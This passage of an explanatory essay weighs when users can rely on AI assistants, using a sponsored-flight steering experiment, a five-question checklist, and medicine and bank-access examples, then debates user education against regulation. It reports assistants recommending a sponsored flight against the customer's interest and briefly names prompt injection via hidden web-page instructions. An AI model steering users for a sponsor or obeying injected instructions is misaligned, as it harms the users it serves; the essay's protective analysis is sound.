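The table takes her a minute and saves her $138. Knowing for certain that the site was honest would save her $141, only $3 more, and no real audit could make her certain. For this purchase, she gains more by making the choice easy to check than by trying to find out whether the developer is good.

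Good instructions from the site also help less than one might expect. When Maier and colleagues had the site tell GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, the model recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. It never recommended that flight when the customer asked for a table.

These dollar figures depend on the experiment's large price gap. The user's own flights cost $780 and $720, so the same rates would give average losses of $28 and 60 cents. The request was less effective with one small IBM model, which still chose the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

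### Five questions before handing over a task

A user can apply this reasoning to other tasks by asking five questions:

1. What exactly is the task? "Help with travel" is too broad.
2. What is the worst she could lose, counting health and privacy as well as money?
3. Would she notice a mistake, and would she notice it in time?
4. Could she undo what the assistant did?
5. Which condition lacks evidence: the assistant's competence, its alignment with her, the developer's competence, or the developer's motives?

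A user can go ahead with little evidence about the company if the possible loss is small or if she would notice a mistake in time to undo it. Otherwise, she should first try to change the task so that she would notice mistakes, lose less or be able to reverse the result. She then needs outside evidence only for the risks that remain. No experiment has tested whether people who follow these steps make better decisions, but each step uses information that an ordinary user can get.

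| | Booking one flight | Asking about a medicine | Standing access to a bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | The fare, the trip and misuse of her passport number | Serious harm to her health | Everything in the account |
| Would a mistake show? | A wrong date would, but a better flight passed over would not | Perhaps only after the harm | Only if she reads her statements |
| Can she undo it? | Often, for a short time | Not always | Some payments, but not others |
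| Main gap in the evidence | Alignment and the developer's motives | The assistant's competence on her case | All four conditions |

For the flight, asking for the table removes most of the risk of steering, and quickly checking another site may reveal missing airlines. She can check the dates before paying and enter her passport number on the airline's own site. After that, she depends little on the travel company's trustworthiness.

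Suppose a user takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taking it with some of these tablets can damage the kidneys, possibly without early symptoms. The assistant may not know which tablets she takes or how healthy her kidneys are. A table of advantages and drawbacks wouldn't help her much, because she can't check its contents the way she can check a fare.

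If we value the possible harm at $20,000 and the time she would spend calling a pharmacist at $10, she should skip the call only if the assistant is right more than 99.95% of the time. To establish that, an evaluator would need about 6,000 questions like hers, all answered correctly. No published score comes close to showing this for her case. She therefore needs to call before acting on an answer that ibuprofen is safe, but she can follow advice against taking it until she has spoken to the pharmacist, since a mistake would mean only a few more hours of back pain.

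Manzini and colleagues imagine an assistant with access to its user's bank account so that it can pay for a party venue. That access also covers every later payment. The assistant could misread a request, a thief could break into the developer's servers, or a stranger could hide instructions in a web page that the assistant reads. This last risk, called prompt injection, is on a list of ten leading security risks that Maier and colleagues cite.

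Small risks add up when an assistant has permanent access. Suppose a user lets an assistant pay from an account holding $6,000, and there is a 0.1% chance each month that something empties it. Over three years the chance is about 3.5%, and the expected loss is $212. If she gives the assistant a separate card that never holds more than $200, the expected loss falls to about $7, whatever she thinks of the developer. She could also require her approval for each payment, or let the assistant read the account but not pay from it. Manzini and colleagues also mention having the assistant stop at intervals so that the user can review its actions and authorise the next ones.

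Limits on spending don't protect the information in her bank statements. The statements may reveal her salary, debts and clinic visits to an assistant that can read them, and she can't undo that disclosure. She does need evidence about the developer here, such as an outside audit of its security and enforceable terms on how it uses data. If she can't find any, she would do better to make the payments for the party herself.

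### Who should do the judging

Maier and colleagues would put most of the effort into teaching people to use AI. They consider this the most effective response to sponsored assistants because a short lesson about asking for a table costs far less than retraining every commercial assistant. The lesson would also work immediately, even with assistants from companies that no regulator has examined.

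According to Liao and Sundar's summary of *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards argue instead that the public distrusts AI because the regulatory system that could guarantee its trustworthiness is underdeveloped. In their account, auditable documents matter because they help establish what counts as a violation and allow someone to exercise control. Members of the public can then rely on institutions to judge for them, without reading the documents themselves.

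Economies of scale support the institutional view. If ten million users each spent $10 worth of time on the same check, it would cost them $100 million, while a fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million. Tausch and colleagues add that explanations and training, even when they help, shift the burden of judging correctly to users.

Users with little time are a good test of both views. A cleaner who has ten minutes after a night shift to book a flight to a funeral is unlikely to ask herself five questions, and she may never have heard of asking for a table. By Liao and Sundar's account, she will rely on rules of thumb, as will many people who know little about AI. Education alone would therefore tend to help those who already have time and confidence, and leave the others paying for the sponsored flights.

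It also does little for a borrower in financial trouble whose assistant promotes payday loans. Maier and colleagues conclude that the only remaining safeguard in such cases is safety training by the model's developer. But a legislature could also ban paid promotion of these loans, which would protect borrowers whichever model a company used.

Some people will have no choice of assistant. Manzini and colleagues expect that assistants may come to control access to healthcare or government benefits. A man who can apply for housing benefit only through an assistant can't switch to a better one, and he could lose his home if he refuses to use it. He can keep copies of what he submitted, but he mainly needs the right to have a person review the decision, and an authority that checks how often the assistant gets such cases wrong.

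The institutional view also works badly in these cases if the institutions are missing. A small travel site may wait years for an audit, so telling the cleaner to rely on auditors today would leave her unprotected against a hidden commission. Inspectors also can't know what each user wants. They can find out whether a site sells places in its ranking, but only the traveller knows whether she would pay $60 more to avoid leaving home at four in the morning.

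It would make sense for institutions to deal with the faults that users can't see or avoid, such as secret payments, poor security and unfair benefit decisions. Users would still state what they want and check the results they can understand. Regulators could make checking easier by requiring booking assistants to show a neutral comparison before taking payment. The cleaner would then get the comparison without asking for it, although someone would still have to check whether the site had left out any airlines.
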